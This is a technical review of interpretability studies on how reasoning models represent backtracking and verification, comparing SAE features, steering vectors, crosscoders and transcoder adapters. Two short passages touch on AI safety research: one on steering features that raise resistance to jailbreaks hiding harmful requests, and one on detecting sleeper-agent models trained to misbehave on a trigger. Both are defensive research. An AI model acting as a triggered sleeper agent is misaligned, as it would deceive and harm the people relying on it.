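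They first made a short list of keywords for each strategy from passages that show it. The keywords for backtracking are "earlier", "previous", "initial" and "back", and those for verification are "another", "example", "case" and "approach". Neither list includes "wait". They then applied the logit lens to every feature to measure how much it raises each token's score. They kept a feature as a candidate if the ten tokens it raised most included at least two of the strategy's keywords, each raised by more than 0.1. This left 143 features in the Llama model and 357 in Qwen3 across the five strategies.

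Next they tested each remaining feature on 50 partial traces. The model continued each trace for 512 tokens with and without steering, and GPT-4o counted how often the strategy appeared in each continuation. Steering succeeded if the steered text had the higher count. To set the steering strength, they started high and reduced it until the text stopped repeating itself. For each strategy, they chose the feature with the highest success rate to control it.

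The final test used 200 new partial traces from AIME and 200 from GPQA, with three LLM judges voting. The table gives success rates for backtracking, then for verification.

| Method | Llama, AIME | Llama, GPQA | Qwen3, AIME | Qwen3, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the keywords' scores | 30%, 27% | 29%, 39% | 39%, 49% | 40%, 47% |
| Inserting an instruction | 21%, 21% | 35%, 23% | 12%, 23% | 17%, 16% |
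| Steering vector | 67%, 48% | 61%, 52% | 55%, 51% | 80%, 55% |
| SAE feature | 69%, 76% | 78%, 93% | 78%, 70% | 81%, 82% |

The steering vectors follow the method of Venhoff and colleagues. The SAE features outperform these vectors by about 15 points on average across all five strategies. The advantage is 19 to 41 points for verification. For backtracking, it is 17 and 23 points in two of the columns but only 1 or 2 in the others, so an ordinary steering vector sometimes controls backtracking about as well.

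The success rates should be compared with a baseline above zero, because an intervention that changes the text at random will sometimes add a backtrack. Suppose the number of backtracks in a continuation follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of one. Two unrelated continuations will then tie 31% of the time, and each will have more backtracks than the other about 35% of the time. The SAE features do much better than this 35% baseline, while inserted instructions do no better. However, the experiments did not include steering with random directions, which would have measured the true baseline. The judges' prompt also labels the steered text, which could inflate the rates for every method. Human annotators agreed with the judges on 83% of the backtracking examples and 85% of the verification examples, so the inflation is probably modest.

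### Steering at the last layer

Fang and colleagues argue that their features encode more than keywords, since steering with them works far better than raising the keywords' scores directly. In their example, the model is checking different values of a number $m$. Raising the keywords' scores makes it write "let me check m=another value" and carry on as before, while steering with the verification feature makes it look for a new approach.

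The choice of layer weakens this argument. After the last layer, a transformer only normalises the residual stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. If the researchers add $\alpha f$ to that layer's output, as their notation suggests, the scores of all tokens change by roughly

$$\alpha\, W_U f,$$

apart from the rescaling in the normalisation. No later layer can process the added direction, and later positions are affected only through the words that the model has written. So this steering also works by raising the scores of certain tokens. It differs from the keyword baseline in covering the whole vocabulary, with a learned weight for each token, and that may be why the text comes out less clumsy.

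The change of approach in the example can still be real, since opening words such as "Alternatively" can trigger a new attempt, just as "Wait" can trigger reconsideration. But we then learn little from the result about how the model represents the strategy. A brief result on Qwen3-8B is more interesting, because features from layers after the 20th were also effective. Several layers follow these, so their effect may be more than a fixed change in token scores. Comparing them with the last-layer features while blocking the cue words would be a good way to test whether they do more than promote those words.

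The comparison with ReasonScore has the same problem. When Fang and colleagues selected equal numbers of features by the two methods, 61% of the features chosen by their method controlled a strategy in the Llama model, against 33% of those chosen by ReasonScore. In Qwen3 the figures were 52% and 27%. They used last-layer features, which act almost entirely through token scores, so their method has a built-in advantage because it selects on those scores. ReasonScore might do better at layer 19, where it was originally used. Even so, the result confirms that many features active near reasoning words do not control reasoning.

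### Correcting wrong answers

Fang and colleagues also tried to correct wrong responses. They inserted "wait" at the end of the reasoning so that the model would continue, then steered the continuation. A small trained network chose a feature for each trace from a set of fifteen, three for each strategy. As a baseline, they inserted "wait" without steering, which is the control for cue words recommended in the first section.

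In the Llama model on MATH-500, "wait" alone corrected 21% of the wrong responses, compared with 22% for "wait" with a steering vector and 33% for "wait" with an SAE feature. On AIME 2025, the rates were 1%, 2% and 6%. So steering adds to the effect of the cue word, but the choice among five strategies means the gain can't be attributed to backtracking or verification alone.

The average gain over "wait" alone is a 7% improvement in the share of wrong responses corrected, though the abstract describes it as an improvement in accuracy. The two differ because users would not know in advance which responses are wrong, so they would steer correct ones too. The researchers sampled eight responses to each of the 500 problems, and 495 of the 4,000 were wrong. Correcting 33% of those would add about 163 right answers. If steering the other 3,505 responses made the model abandon more than 163 correct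 answers, or 4.7% of them, overall accuracy would fall.

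## Tests of whether reasoning features detect reasoning or wording

The experiments in the previous section used SAE features chosen for their links to particular words, so those features may respond to the words and not to the reasoning around them. Ma and colleagues tested for this problem in several models, including the distilled Llama-8B with the SAE that Galichin and colleagues trained. They inserted a few words into ordinary text and checked whether candidate reasoning features became more active. In their main experiments, 45% to 90% did. They then examined 248 of the remaining features, and none met their definition of a reasoning feature. These results are good evidence that a feature's label needs testing, but weaker evidence about backtracking, because the candidates probably included few backtracking features and the steering experiment was very small.

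### Why sparsity may favour cue words

Suppose a model backtracks in a thousand traces. Most of them contain "wait", but the model abandons a different idea each time. An SAE is trained to minimize reconstruction error plus a penalty for every active feature. A feature for "wait" reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty, because it helps reconstruct the activations in most of the traces. The rest of the activation varies along many directions, with only a little variation in each, so a feature for any one of them would add more to the penalty than it removes from the error. The SAE will therefore tend to represent "wait" and lose the rest.

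Ma and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem. They write an activation from a reasoning trace as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g,$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of the cue and $g$ is random Gaussian variation over $k-1$ other directions, with an expected squared length of 1. All $k$ directions are perpendicular, and the dictionary $W$ consists of exactly these directions. Any loss must then come from the sparsity penalty and not from a gap in the dictionary. The strengths $z$ minimise

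$$\lVert h - Wz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i| .$$

Because the directions are perpendicular, this splits into a separate problem for each one. If $h$ has the coordinate $x$ along a direction, the best strength is $x$ moved towards zero by $\lambda/2$, or zero if $x$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$ in size. The cue therefore keeps a strength of $a - \lambda/2$, provided $a$ is larger than that threshold. The other coordinates have a typical size of $b/\sqrt{k-1}$. As $k$ grows they shrink, until nearly all of them fall below the threshold. The theorem bounds how much of their squared length survives on average:

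$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=2}^{k} z_i^2\Big] \le b^2\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}.$$

For example, let $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, so that the cue and the varied content start with equal squared lengths. The cue keeps a strength of 0.9, or 81% of its squared length, whatever the value of $k$. The exact shares below come from a formula in the proof:

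| Directions for the varied content | Typical coordinate (threshold 0.1) | Share kept | Theorem's upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 15% | 48% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 1.2% | 5.4% |
| 900 | 0.03 | 0.04% | 0.3% |

A similar result holds for SAEs that keep only the $K$ largest strengths, like the one for R1's mathematics traces. With $K = 10$ and 1,000 directions, such an SAE keeps at most about 17% of the varied content.

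Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments and acknowledge that it leaves out how an SAE learns its dictionary. The theorem's most important assumption here is that the cue is the only stable part of reasoning. Mathematically, $v_1$ need not represent a word. If a model had one direction for "this approach is failing" that recurred whenever it backtracked, that direction would also be stable, and the penalty would preserve it too. The theorem shows that sparsity favours recurring directions, but only experiments can show whether those directions represent words or changes of plan.

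The problem also affects difference-of-means vectors. In the same model, $g$ averages to zero, so a difference of means over many traces would keep only $a\,v_1$ and lose the varied content completely, even without a sparsity penalty. Yet the steering vector that Ward and colleagues took from the base model passed a logit lens check for "wait", which is some evidence that a stable direction can represent more than a cue word.

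### Injecting tokens into ordinary text

Ma and colleagues set three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature:

- It is reliably active on text that involves reasoning, and much less active on other text.
- It stays inactive on text that merely contains phrases common in reasoning traces, such as "therefore".
- It responds in the same way when someone rewords a passage without changing the reasoning.

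To find candidates, they compared 1,000 reasoning texts with 1,000 texts from the Pile, a large collection of general writing, all cut to 64 tokens. They did this with two reasoning datasets: s1K-1.1, which has traces by Gemini and R1 on 1,000 hard mathematics problems, and General Inquiry, which covers science, logic puzzles and everyday decisions.

They recorded each feature's highest activation in each text and calculated Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation. They kept the 100 features with the largest d as candidates. This selection applies the criterion about reasoning text, and later experiments test the other two criteria.

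The researchers then listed the tokens that most strongly activated each candidate feature and inserted a few of them into passages from the Pile. They tried eight variants, such as scattering three tokens through the passage, inserting short sequences of two or three tokens, or putting three tokens at the front, so that an article on gardening might begin "wait but hmm". For each variant, they compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones, again using Cohen's d, and classified the feature by its largest d. With that many passages, the standard error of d is about 0.06, so picking the best of eight variants would rarely lift an unresponsive feature to 0.2.

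The table shows the number of candidates in each class for the distilled Llama and its base model. The researchers also required the three token-driven effects to be statistically significant.

| Model | Reasoning text | Token-driven (d ≥ 0.8) | Partially (0.5–0.8) | Weakly (0.2–0.5) | Context-dependent (below 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Llama-8B, layer 19 | s1K-1.1 | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
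| Distilled Llama-8B, layer 19 | General Inquiry | 25 | 14 | 20 | 41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | s1K-1.1 | 37 | 18 | 28 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | General Inquiry | 26 | 17 | 24 | 33 |

The 14 main settings cover the distilled model and two Gemma 3 models, and the range across them is 45% to 90%. Including the settings in the appendices widens the range to 43% to 96%.

The headline figures include the weakly token-driven features. If activation strengths were normally distributed, a random altered passage would activate a feature more strongly than a random unaltered one only 56% of the time at a d of 0.2, and 71% of the time at a d of 0.8. Counting only medium and large effects leaves 58 of the distilled model's 100 candidates on s1K-1.1 and 39 on General Inquiry. Wording clearly affects many of these features, but whether it drives most of them depends on the dataset and the cutoff.

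The base model's candidate features separated reasoning from other text better than the distilled model's did, with an average d of 0.85 against 0.68 on s1K-1.1 and 1.02 against 0.78 on General Inquiry. The layers and SAEs differ, so the gap may mean little. But a model without reasoning training still has many features that distinguish reasoning traces from other text, so making this distinction can't be evidence that a feature takes part in reasoning.

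Inserting a word can also change what a passage means. "Wait" suggests hesitation even in an article on gardening, so a real feature for doubt might respond to it a little. It therefore matters how closely the altered passages match real reasoning. Ma and colleagues report that at layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B, the average feature strength rose from 417 to 550, nearly the 558 on reasoning text. The median rose from 26 to 69, only about a third of the way to the 144 on reasoning text. A few very strong features probably account for most of the match in the averages.

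### Searching for counterexamples

Ma and colleagues then tested the context-dependent features with reworded text. For each feature, they gave Gemini 3 Pro the tokens and passages that activated it most strongly and prompted Gemini to guess what the feature detects. Gemini then wrote five passages without reasoning that were meant to activate the feature, and five paraphrases of real reasoning that were meant not to. A passage without reasoning counted as a false positive if the feature's activation rose above half its maximum on reasoning text. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search stopped after three false positives and three false negatives, or after ten rounds, and Gemini gave a verdict on the feature.

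None of the 248 features passed. For the distilled Llama, the researchers examined 20 features from each dataset, and Gemini classified 33 of these 40 as confounds with high confidence. Another 117 features from Llama-3.1-8B and two Gemma 2 models failed.

Some of the published counterexamples, all from Gemma-3-4B, are convincing. Feature 4010, for example, evidently detects the phrase "First, I need to". It is active when the model begins a problem about marbles with those words, and just as active on "First, I need to wipe the table", but inactive on a paraphrase that adds up the same marbles without the phrase.

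Other counterexamples are doubtful. Feature 14872 activates on a text about someone assembling a bookshelf who has to work out from the position of the holes which board goes at the bottom. Gemini classified this text as containing no reasoning, although it describes an inference. For feature 491, the writer of the original passage plans which aspects of AI ethics to consider, while one paraphrase only states where the ethical risks are greatest. The paraphrase no longer contains any planning, so a planning feature should be inactive on it.

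The criteria are also very strict. A feature that classifies 95% of natural passages correctly could still fail, because a capable language model needs to find only a handful of exceptions, however rare they are in ordinary text. Ma and colleagues report no feature of any kind that passes, so readers can't tell whether the models lack reasoning features or the test is too hard for any feature. Running the same search on a feature for an abstract but uncontroversial concept, such as sarcasm, would help settle this.

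Even if the result holds, it applies only to single features. Ma and colleagues say it does not rule out features that respond to both a cue and the reasoning behind it, or reasoning that the model represents across many features.

### Were there backtracking features among the candidates?

The 64-token limit is a serious problem for studying backtracking. If the researchers kept the start of each trace, as truncation usually does, almost all of their reasoning text comes from the opening lines, where the model restates the problem and makes a plan but has little to abandon yet. The confounds they found fit this explanation, since many features responded to planning phrases such as "Let's break down" and "I need to figure out", or to formal framing such as "We are given". Even if the texts came from the middle of traces, 64 tokens would often be too few to include both an attempt and the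 decision to abandon it.

Ma and colleagues also selected their candidates by Cohen's d rather than ReasonScore. Two other rankings they tried on Gemma-3-4B gave similar results, but both also compare reasoning text with general text. They do not report how many of their candidates were among the 46 features that Galichin and colleagues picked by hand. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* chooses features by their effect on the output, a method that depends less on what activates a feature, but Ma and colleagues did not test features chosen this way.

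Galichin and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply. Their finding that the features have no close match in the base model wouldn't answer the objection. A model trained on R1's traces learns R1's phrasing as well as its reasoning, so a feature for the phrasing could also be missing from the base model.

A direct test would run the injection experiment on those 46 features, using passages of several hundred tokens. An experimenter could also compare passages where the model writes "Wait" and changes course with passages where it writes "Wait" and carries on as before. If a feature detects backtracking rather than the word, it should activate more strongly when the model changes course.

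### How much context a feature depends on

The closest thing to a follow-up comes from other researchers. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, repeated the injection test on the distilled Llama with the same SAE. They also measured how much of the preceding text affects each feature. If $z$ is the feature's strength at the current token and $x_t$ is the input embedding of an earlier token or the current one, then

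$$J_t = \left\lVert \frac{\partial z}{\partial x_t} \right\rVert_2^2, \qquad p_t = \frac{J_t}{\sum_s J_s}, \qquad H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t .$$

$J_t$ is the feature's sensitivity to a small change in token $t$, and $p_t$ is that token's share of the total. The entropy $H$, called nonlocality, is 0 bits if a single token has all the influence and 2 bits if four tokens share it equally. Unlike the search for counterexamples, calculating $H$ doesn't require a language model to write or judge anything.

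At layer 19, token-driven features averaged 4.38 bits, equivalent to about 21 tokens with equal influence, and context-dependent features averaged 4.68 bits, or about 26 tokens. When one feature from each class was compared, the context-dependent one had the higher value 73% of the time. The two measures therefore partly agree, but the gap between the averages is small. Even the token-driven features do not depend on one word alone. Some of this dependence on other tokens may be unavoidable, since every activation in the middle of a transformer mixes in some context.

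Lin and colleagues also replaced the pass-or-fail rewording test with a graded score. They measured how much of a feature's strength remains after a paraphrase and subtracted how much remains after shuffling the original's words. A positive score means the feature keeps more of its strength when the meaning is preserved than when only the words are. The median score rose steadily from the token-driven class to the context-dependent class. The features therefore differ in how much they depend on wording, which the count of zero genuine features doesn't show.

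Across 98 features, nonlocality had a weak negative correlation with ReasonScore (−0.21). This does not prove that Galichin and colleagues' features are word detectors, but it gives no reason to expect them to do better on injection than the candidates Ma and colleagues tested.

### What a feature detects and what it does

Token injection and paraphrases show when a feature is active, but a feature can steer the model even if its label is misleading. Lin and colleagues found an example in the distilled Llama. They examined 25 SAE features that another team's method selects for resisting jailbreaks that hide a harmful request inside harmless-looking text. Of these features, 21 were active almost exclusively on the first token of the prompt, regardless of the prompt's content. Steering with those 21 raised the share of attacks that the model resisted from 51% to 91%. Steering with the other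 four, which do respond to content, resulted in 50%, and steering with a random direction of the same length as the 21-feature vector resulted in 63%. The 21 features therefore apparently don't increase resistance by recognising harmful requests.

The same could be true of backtracking, so failing the injection test does not refute a steering result. But it removes one reason for interpreting that result as control over backtracking itself, and that interpretation then has to depend on test 3.

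Ma and colleagues ran one small steering experiment. They took the top three features for s1K-1.1 in layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B and added each at strength 2:

| Feature | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The abstract describes these as "minimal changes", which is hard to accept. Steering feature 1053 reduced the model's correct answers on GPQA Diamond from 75 to 27. Guessing among the four options would give about 25%, so a score of 13.6% suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer. The steering probably damaged the text, which would fail test 4. Strength 2 came from work on a different model and SAE, and it may be too strong here. Without other strengths or random features for comparison, the experiment provides little evidence about what these features do. It also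 leaves out the distilled Llama, the only reasoning model in the study.

Lin and colleagues steered the distilled Llama and included random features, a control the ReasonScore experiment lacked. They steered with a fifth of the SAE's features at once, choosing those with the highest nonlocality, the lowest nonlocality, or a random set of the same size. They also steered with feature 3466 alone, which they selected by ReasonScore. The table gives the average accuracy over four responses to each MATH-500 problem.

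| Steering | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 4,214 |
| Highest nonlocality | 91.1% | 3,918 |
| Lowest nonlocality | 90.3% | 4,095 |
| Random features | 90.1% | 3,944 |
| Feature 3466 alone | 90.4% | 3,894 |

Random features produced a gain of 3.6 points, almost as much as the 3.9 points from the feature selected by ReasonScore. The features with the highest nonlocality beat the random ones by 1 point, but that is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. All four interventions also shortened the traces, which doesn't fit the idea that they work by adding reflection.

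The random set is an imperfect control for feature 3466 because it contains thousands of features and the researchers tuned its strength on part of MATH-500. A single random feature at strength 2 would be a fairer comparison. Still, if steering with random features can add 3.6 points, the gains of up to 2.2 points that Galichin and colleagues report on the same benchmark are not evidence that their features improve reasoning in particular. The effect may also be peculiar to this model, since steering by high or low nonlocality lowered scores in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B.

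### Complete and incomplete solutions

Properties of a text other than its wording can also be mistaken for reasoning. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, tried to find features for good reasoning by comparing successful and unsuccessful traces. They used a public collection of traces produced during reinforcement learning, each with a reward between −1 and 3, and labelled 1,000 traces with a reward of at least 2 as good and 1,000 with a reward of at most 0.5 as bad. They then trained an SAE with 16,384 features on layer 22 of Llama-3.1-8B as it read these traces. The reward affected the choice of traces but not the training objective.

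The researchers used the silhouette score to measure how well the features separate good traces from bad. The score is near 1 when each trace lies much closer to its own class than to the other, and near 0 when the classes overlap. It was 0.005 with all the features, and rose to 0.79 when the researchers kept only the features that individually separated the classes and used UMAP to project the high-dimensional data onto a plane. As they acknowledge, the higher score is circular because they chose the features for the same property they then measured.

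Nagilla and colleagues next examined what could explain the remaining separation. A simple classifier that counts words and phrases, without using the model's activations, told good traces from bad with an AUC of 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a random good trace scores higher than a random bad one, so guessing gives 0.5. On new traces the AUC was 0.75. A classifier given only the trace's length, whether the reasoning section was closed, and whether there was a boxed final answer reached 0.70. Among the good traces, 99% had a boxed answer and the median length was 1,211 words, compared with 69% and 453 words for the bad ones. They conclude that the features mostly reflect whether the model finished its solution, not how well it reasoned.

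Completeness is clearly a confound, but there is weaker evidence that it explains most of the separation. The word-counting classifier still scored 0.83 after the researchers removed digits and answer-formatting words, so it must have been using other differences in vocabulary, perhaps because the bad traces came from different kinds of problem. The 0.70 figure is also uncertain, with a reported spread of ±0.20.

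As a further control, they ran the same analysis with an SAE trained on ordinary text, and none of its features separated the classes well enough to pass their selection threshold. They infer that the score of 0.79 comes from fitting the SAE to these traces. Overfitting is likely, since that SAE has 16,384 features and was trained on only 8,000 examples (500 steps of 16). However, the control differs in both the kind of text and the use of rewards. The researchers note that training another SAE on unfiltered traces from the same collection would separate the two effects.

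The experiment does not use steering or look for backtracking, but the confound could easily affect a search for self-verification features. Traces that break off early often have no answer to check, so if an experimenter compares correct traces with incorrect ones, a feature that is active near any final answer will look like a self-verification feature. Comparing only traces of similar length that all reach an answer would remove most of the confound.

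## What reasoning training changes inside the model

Most experiments so far look inside one model at a time. Comparing a base model with its reasoning version, called model diffing, can show what the training added. Three such comparisons examine features related to hesitation and backtracking. Galichin and colleagues report that their reasoning features are missing from the base model. Troitskii and colleagues find that many of the features affecting the probability of "wait" exist in both models. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative comparison. It traces hesitation words to a small set of new features that draw mostly on what the base model already computes. Training therefore probably links an existing representation to the word "Wait", although nobody has established what that representation means.

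### Fine-tuning a dictionary along with the model

Two SAEs trained separately number their features differently, so it is hard to tell which feature in one corresponds to which in the other. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues) avoids this by training an SAE on the original model and then continuing to train it on the fine-tuned model or on new text. Each feature keeps its number, so they can measure how far its direction turns at each stage.

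Galichin and colleagues applied the method to the two Llamas. They started with an SAE trained on the base model's activations on SlimPajama, a general pretraining dataset. They then switched the text to R1's traces and the model to the distilled one, one at a time, in both orders. At each stage they looked for the 46 features they had verified by hand from a separate SAE trained on the distilled model. They counted a feature as present if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of any feature in that stage's SAE.

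| Stage | Model | Text | Verified features present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | base | general | 0% |
| Text switched | base | reasoning traces | 4% |
| Model switched | distilled | general | 0% |
| Text switched, then model | distilled | reasoning traces | 60% |
| Model switched, then text | distilled | reasoning traces | 51% |

The researchers conclude that most of the features emerge only with reasoning training. The base model's zero on general text is weak evidence for this, because the distilled model also got zero on that text, even though the researchers found the features in that model. An SAE trained on general text is unlikely to learn features that are mostly active in reasoning traces, and this could explain the base model's zero too.

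The 4% figure, which is two features, is more informative. Both it and the 51% figure come from one round of training on reasoning traces, so the difference between them must come from the model or from the extra round of training on general text. Something at layer 19 probably differs between the two Llamas. But even with the right model and text, the method misses at least 40% of the features. Galichin and colleagues suggest that this is because they fine-tuned the SAE instead of training it from scratch.

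A useful control would be to look in the base model for random features from the distilled model's SAE, such as those for punctuation or chemistry. The 4% would be strong evidence about reasoning if 70% of these random features had a match in the base model on reasoning traces, but weak evidence if only 10% did.

The threshold also matters. Bricken and colleagues used 0.7 for a different purpose, to find features whose direction had turned a lot when the model or the text changed. They were studying sleeper agents, models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. Of the 169 features that fell below 0.7 on both routes, Claude linked 12% to the hidden behaviour, compared with 4% of random features. When they replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model, Claude still flagged 17%. They therefore describe the method as sensitive but prone to false positives, and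 warn that fine-tuning may rotate a model's whole representation without changing how it works in any important way.

Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that such a rotation could hide a match. A difference in how the two SAEs divide up the same content could also hide one. Suppose the distilled model's SAE has one feature for doubt, while the base model's SAE represents the same direction as an equal mix of three perpendicular features. The doubt feature's cosine with each of the three is 1/√3, or about 0.58, so the test would count it as absent even though the base model's SAE can reproduce it exactly.

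### A dictionary shared by two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced another way to match features in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. A crosscoder is an SAE that reads the activations of both models on the same text and rebuilds both from one list of strengths. If $a^B$ and $a^R$ are the activations of the base and reasoning models, then

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{B}a^{B} + W_{\text{enc}}^{R}a^{R} + b\big), \qquad \hat a^{B} = W_{\text{dec}}^{B}f + b^{B}, \qquad \hat a^{R} = W_{\text{dec}}^{R}f + b^{R}.$$

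Each feature $j$ has a single strength $f_j$ but two directions, $d_j^B$ and $d_j^R$, one for each model. If the base model makes no use of a feature, training should shrink $d_j^B$ to zero. Researchers therefore classify features by the relative lengths of the two directions:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^R\rVert - \lVert d_j^B\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^R\rVert, \lVert d_j^B\rVert)}\right).$$

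A value near 0 means that only the base model has the feature, a value near 0.5 means that both models share it, and a value near 1 means that only the reasoning model has it.

This classification can be wrong, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed for a base model and a chat model in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. The original crosscoder gives each feature a direction in each model, and its sparsity penalty grows with the lengths of both. Suppose a feature of strength 1 contributes a vector of length 1 to the reasoning model's activations and one of length 0.08 to the base model's, and the penalty is 0.2 times the length. The best length $d$ for the base model's direction minimises $(0.08 - d)^2 + 0.2\,d$, which gives $d = 0$. The feature then looks new even though the base model has a weak version of it.

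A concept that is equally strong in both models can also look new. The crosscoder can represent it with one shared feature, or with two features that are always active together, one for each model. If each direction has length 1 and the strength is $f$, the penalty is $2f$ either way, so it does not favour the shared feature, which is the correct description.

Minder and colleagues found that in Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 features the original crosscoder assigned only to the chat model had one of these problems. A variant called BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch and doesn't penalise length, largely avoided both.

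### Features that raise or lower the probability of "wait"

Troitskii and colleagues trained a crosscoder of the original kind, with 32,768 features, on layer 15 of the two Llamas. To find features involved in hesitation, they cut reasoning traces off just before a "wait" and estimated how much each feature contributed to the probability $M$ that "wait" comes next:

$$m_j \approx f_j\; d_j^{R\,\top}\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a^R}.$$

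This linear approximation, also used in attribution patching, estimates how far $M$ would fall if the experimenter set the feature's strength to zero. For example, a feature with strength 2 whose direction has a dot product of 0.03 with the gradient adds about 6 percentage points. The researchers averaged these scores over 620 cut-off traces and kept the 50 features that raised the probability most and the 50 that lowered it most.

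Both groups contained many shared features, and none of the 50 that raise the probability of "wait" belonged to the base model alone. The group that lowers it had more features classed as new, which would mean that reasoning training also teaches the model when not to hesitate. But the researchers advise taking the classification "with a grain of salt" because of the problems that Minder and colleagues identified. The crosscoder is therefore better evidence about which features affect "wait" than about which are new.

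The features that raise the probability were mostly active on "wait" and "But". Those that lower it were more varied. One was active on full stops at the end of the reasoning and another on final answers, which makes sense because there is less reason to reconsider when the response is nearly finished.

The researchers then steered with each of the 100 features on one problem, finding three prime numbers that add up to 100. They tried ten strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, where a strength of 1 adds a vector as long as the activation. Adding the features that lower the probability of "wait" delayed the next "wait", as expected. Adding the features that raise the probability also delayed it slightly on average, instead of bringing it forward as expected. The researchers attribute this to steering too hard.

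Some features did change the reasoning in recognisable ways. One made the model return to its original approach. Adding another made it wrap up, while subtracting that feature made it look for other possibilities. But a feature described as uncertainty mainly made the model repeat that it didn't know, and this looping text fails test 4. A single prompt is also weak evidence for labels like these.

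A larger test used four features on 100 MATH-500 problems for which the unsteered response contained "wait". The researchers steered only the first 100 tokens, since steering the whole response damaged it. GPT-5-nano rated each steered response from 1 to 100 on how well it matched the feature's label. Without steering, the model solved 81 of the problems.

| Feature | Effect on "wait" probability | Problems solved | Median change in length | Match with label |
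|---|---|---|---|---|
| 188 | lowers | 84 | +28% | 83 |
| 744 | lowers | 81 | +39% | 58 |
| 25929 | lowers | 79 | +21% | 31 |
| 31748 | raises | 61 | +45% | 36 |

All four features lengthened the responses, including the three that make "wait" less likely, and none clearly improved accuracy. The extra length may come from the disturbance itself, since adding a vector 1.5 times as long as the activation could easily cause errors that the model then has to correct. The experiment did not include random features as a control, so it doesn't pass test 2.

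### Learning only the difference

Hu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the distilled model DeepSeek made from it. In each layer of these models, attention moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately. A transcoder is a sparse dictionary like an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Hu and colleagues' transcoder adapters predict only the part of the output that reasoning training changed.

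To train them, the researchers built a copy of the reasoning model in which every MLP comes from the base model. They then added an adapter $T_\ell$ beside each one:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{R}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}^{B}_\ell(h'_\ell) + T_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The researchers trained only the adapters, so that the copy would reproduce the reasoning model's next-token predictions and its residual stream at every layer, with a penalty that kept most features inactive. There are 8,192 features in each of 28 layers, about 229,000 in total. In the adapter the researchers studied most closely, an average of 1.4 features per layer are active on a token. Unlike SAE features, which have to reconstruct the whole activation, these features only have to reproduce a change, so each represents something that training added to the MLPs.

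The baseline is a hybrid model with the reasoning model's attention, the base model's MLPs and no adapter. It almost never writes "wait", averages about 1,200 tokens per response and solves 5% of AIME 2025, so the changes to attention alone are not enough to produce hesitation. It is unknown whether the changes to the MLPs would be enough with the base model's attention, because the adapters always run with the reasoning model's attention.

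With adapters, the copy writes responses as long as the reasoning model's and typically recovers 50 to 90% of the accuracy gain. Its most likely next token differs from the reasoning model's 9 to 14% of the time, depending on how sparse the adapter is, compared with 28.5% for the hybrid. However, 17.7% of the copy's responses on AIME 2025 broke down into repetition, which never happened with the reasoning model.

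Hu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini classify 7,000 adapter features using the passages where each feature was most active and the tokens it promotes. It labeled 48% as general language features, 37% as features for mathematics, science or code, and 8.6% as specific to reasoning models. They suggest that training may have changed the model's domain knowledge more than its way of reasoning. This reading is tentative because a few features active at decisive moments could matter more than thousands of features for notation.

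### Tracing a "Wait" through the model

To see what produces hesitation, the researchers drew attribution graphs. The nodes are the input tokens, the adapter features and the scores for possible next tokens, and each link estimates how much one node contributes to another. The base model's computation carries influence between nodes but isn't itself shown as nodes.

The main example is an AIME 2025 problem in which the task is to find the sum of all bases $b > 9$ where 17 divides 97. In base $b$, 17 is $b + 7$ and 97 is $9b + 7$. Since $9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) - 56$, $b + 7$ must divide 56, so the only possible bases are 21 and 49. After about 1,100 tokens the model gives the correct sum, 70, and the most likely next token is "Wait".

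The largest contributions to "Wait" come from hesitation output features, which are adapter features that promote words of this kind. The very few other adapter features they depend on are template features, which are active only on the prompt's formatting tokens, such as the marker that opens the user's turn. The rest of the hesitation features' input comes from the tokens of the text through the base model's computation. Earlier uses of "Wait" also contribute directly, which suggests that the model produces the word partly by copying those earlier uses.

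The graph contains no adapter features for checking or uncertainty, and the answer "70" contributes almost nothing. The researchers saw similar graphs elsewhere, including one case where a typo in the prompt seems to have confused the model. They conclude that the two groups of features are broadly responsible for hesitation. If so, the model may write "Wait" after an answer mostly because of where it is in the response, without having found anything wrong.

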